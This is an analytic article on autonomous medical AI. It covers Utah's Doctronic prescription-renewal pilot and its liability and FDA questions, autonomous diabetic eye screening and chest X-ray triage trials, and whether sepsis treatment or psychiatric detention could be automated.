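The nine overcautious escalations take up a doctor's time and perhaps delay the patient's medicine. The six disputed renewals matter more for safety because in the third phase they would go straight to the pharmacy, and a 10% sample would include fewer than one of them on average.

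About three months into the Doctronic pilot, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors up to then as "minor-to-moderate" at most. An outside team that tried to break the system found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

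Agreement between the doctors and the AI is weak evidence that the AI can work alone. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, relying on information the chatbot had collected. If the chatbot failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor probably would not know about it either. The doctors also reviewed the AI's recommendation instead of first recording their own, so automation bias could have raised the agreement rate.

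The figures also don't measure what happened to patients afterwards. A renewal that both the AI and the doctor approved could still have caused a bleed, or it could have prevented a stroke in someone who would otherwise have run out of tablets. The state said in its update that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

A better test would have independent doctors interview a random sample of the same patients without seeing the AI's output. It would also measure how often two doctors agree, since some of the six disputed renewals may be cases on which doctors themselves disagree. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review.

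### The medical board's objections and the state's reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that renewing a prescription involves clinical judgment about the dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the treatment still works. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave Straight Arrow News the example of a patient who mentions a headache or rash that may or may not come from the drug.

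The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials wrote that medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch and that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor checked every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory.

This is a good answer for the first phase, but the members were worried about the second, when the AI starts authorising renewals by itself. The board has since set up a working group that reviews new proposals with the state, so doctors now have more influence than they did at the launch.

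### Doctronic's case and Michelle Mello's concerns

Doctronic says that all but five of Utah's counties have areas that are short of primary care doctors, and that patients become ill when they run out of medicine. It charges $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors. The case for automated renewal is strong for patients who take the same tablets for years and struggle to get an appointment.

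The company's claims about safety are less convincing. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but no published result from the pilot supports this. The company also told Utah that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The company's own researchers did that study, and the cases were not prescription renewals. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of cases, so in at least 18% the treatment plans counted as matching even though the diagnoses differed. Many minor illnesses get the same treatment, but the researchers may also have defined a match loosely.

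Michelle Mello of Stanford University wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its AI injures someone. According to TechTarget, she also warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a system after approval with less scrutiny than the original received.

The contract preserves a patient's right to sue Doctronic, which carries malpractice insurance for the AI. Each prescription also bears a licensed doctor's name, but Utah has agreed not to discipline her merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal made by the AI, if she has no direct contact with the patient. Her name may therefore appear on thousands of prescriptions she has never read. An injured patient could still try to sue her, which would make her an example of Elish's moral crumple zone. The clearest solution would be for the contract to make Doctronic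 liable for the AI's errors.

The state now says participants must have insurance that covers the AI's errors or enough money to pay claims themselves, and that they may not broadly disclaim liability in their terms of use.

Utah has expanded its programme quickly but openly. Stevens (2026) reported the latest pilots in October in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three. August AI renews prescriptions and checks for suicidal thoughts, Expect Fitness draws up pelvic-floor exercise plans, and Nolla Health diagnoses acne from photographs and prescribes creams. In less than a year, the programme went from letting AI renew a clinician's prescription to letting it start treatment.

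Nolla's rules are stricter than Doctronic's. At first, two doctors must approve each prescription. For the AI to move past this stage, its decisions must match theirs at least 95% of the time, and it must never miss a case it should have stopped. Doctronic's 91% would not meet that standard, although acne creams and prescription renewals are different tasks. In the acne and exercise pilots, doctors must also resume full review after a severe injury.

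### The FDA and the bill to let AI prescribe

A chatbot that decides whether a patient should keep taking a drug looks like a medical device under the FDA's guidance, which exempts only software that supports a clinician. But in January 2026 the agency declined to comment on Doctronic and said the matter was outside its remit, according to Becker's. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

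This position is hard to reconcile with the FDA's own August 2026 discussion paper, which puts prescribing at the most autonomous end of its scale. The FDA could still act, because Utah can waive only its own rules. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told Politico that the agency might leave the matter to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or enforce the device rules later.

Federal law also requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed by law, which helps explain why a doctor's name stays on Utah's renewals. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would allow AI to qualify as that practitioner if the state authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it. Doctronic has temporary state authorisation but apparently no FDA approval, clearance or authorisation.

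The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and has not become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, as a 2023 version did at the end of the previous Congress. In November 2026, Holland & Knight still listed the federal prescription requirement among the limits on Utah's pilots. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed state licences for AI medical services.

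### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

In April 2018, long before Utah's pilot, the FDA authorised software to make a screening decision without a specialist. The software, IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes. Within minutes, the software issues an instruction either to see an eye specialist or to return for screening in 12 months. If the images are too poor, it gives no result.

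Abràmoff and colleagues reported the pivotal trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with expert readings of more detailed images. Among the 819 people they could analyse, the software had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%. Both exceeded the minimums of 85% and 82.5% set before the trial.

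About 24% of the participants had disease serious enough to refer. Among 1,000 similar patients, the software would refer about 209 of the 240 with disease that serious and miss 31. It would also refer about 71 of the other 760. A specialist would soon correct the needless referrals, but the 31 missed patients might have to wait until the next year's screening. The disease usually worsens slowly enough that the next screening would catch many of them in time if they come back.

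Later evidence suggests that the main benefit is that more people get screened. In a trial published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, Wolf and colleagues offered 164 young people with diabetes either an immediate AI eye examination or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist. The trial was too small and short to show whether screening saved anyone's sight.

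Accuracy also varies between products, so a clinic can't infer one product's accuracy from another's. In 2021 Lee and colleagues tested seven algorithms on images from nearly 24,000 American veterans and found sensitivities from 51% to 86%. In 2025 a team led by Alicja Rudnicka and Adnan Tufail reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* on eight commercial systems tested on 1.2 million images from north-east London. Their sensitivities ranged from 84% to 99% for disease that might need treatment or closer monitoring. The two studies used different patients and standards, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress.

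### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European class IIb certification for ChestLink. This software writes the final report on a chest X-ray if it is highly confident the image is normal, and leaves every other image to a radiologist. A hospital first runs it on old X-rays, then uses it under supervision, and then lets it report alone. Utah plans to take a similar approach with prescriptions.

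Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on past X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals and published the results in *Radiology* in 2023. It classed 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays as needing a radiologist, a sensitivity of 99%. The hospitals' original reports had a sensitivity of 72%, probably in part because radiologists don't always mention minor or long-standing findings.

This caution means the software can handle few X-rays on its own. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 8% of all the X-rays. It also cleared ten abnormal ones, so about one in 13 of the X-rays it would have reported as normal was abnormal. Only one of the ten had a critical abnormality. A hospital with more healthy patients, such as one that does many routine checks, would save more time and have fewer errors among the cleared images.

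In 2024 the same group tested a different product and found that it could clear about half of the normal X-rays at a sensitivity of 98%. But its mistakes were on average more serious than the radiologists', which an error count alone would not have shown. The researchers suggested this was because radiologists, unlike the AI, had information about why the patient had the X-ray.

### What these systems have in common

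All of these systems do a narrow task for a patient who has asked for a service or agreed to an examination. Each also has a way to pass difficult cases to a clinician. They differ more in what happens after a mistake:

| | Prescription renewal, third phase | Eye screening | Normal chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most worrying error | Renewing a drug that has become unsafe | Missing disease | Missing an abnormality |
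| Next chance to catch it | Pharmacist, sample review or next clinician visit | Next year's screening | Doctor who ordered the X-ray, if symptoms persist |
| Who accepts liability | Company carries malpractice insurance, but a doctor is named as prescriber | Developer says it accepts liability and carries malpractice insurance | Depends on the contract and national law |

Referral to a clinician protects only the patients whose cases the system flags as difficult. The 31 people with missed eye disease in the example never reach the specialist, because the software classified them as not needing one. When a system handles a case alone, safety depends on its accuracy and on the next chance to find a mistake. That later check is least certain for the X-ray software, which is a good reason for its cautious design.

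Liability matters partly because a company that pays for errors has a reason to look for them. The AMA has said since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability when those systems fail. Europe's revised product liability rules, which expressly cover software, apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The rules should make it easier to claim against a manufacturer, but a patient whose tumour was missed would still have to show that the software was defective.

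### Sepsis treatment and psychiatric detention

Utah's policy office says it is less willing to test a use of AI when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. It has kept emergency care and unstable patients out of its pilots, so sepsis treatment would not currently qualify.

Some parts of sepsis care could meet the conditions. Automatically ordering a lactate test for a flagged patient is a narrow, low-risk task, and a clinician would see the result. Automatically starting antibiotics is harder to justify. Most sepsis alerts are false alarms, so software that ordered antibiotics for every alert would treat many patients needlessly, and nobody can take back a dose that causes a severe allergic reaction.

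Delaying sepsis treatment is also dangerous, and an alert does not guarantee prompt treatment. A hospital might reasonably test an automatic first dose of antibiotics for patients with very high scores and no recorded allergy, with a nurse able to stop it. Cultures and later examinations would show many of the needless treatments, so researchers could measure the error rate. But the hospital or the developer would first have to accept liability for the order, and a trial would have to show that patients did better than with an ordinary alert. A clinician should still decide whether to give several litres of fluid, operate or withdraw treatment, because those decisions depend on much more than a sepsis score.

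Psychiatric detention fails nearly every condition for letting a system act without a clinician. The task isn't narrow, because the legal test covers much more than the risk of suicide. Patients haven't asked for the service, and releasing them later doesn't give back the time they lost. They can appeal to a tribunal only after they have been detained. A company could insure itself against claims for wrongful detention, but money would be a poor remedy for lost liberty.

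A pilot like Utah's could not show that automated detention was safe, because staff can rarely tell afterwards which detentions were unnecessary. Even if doctors and software agreed on every one of 250 cases, their agreement would not show how many of those patients would have been safe at home.
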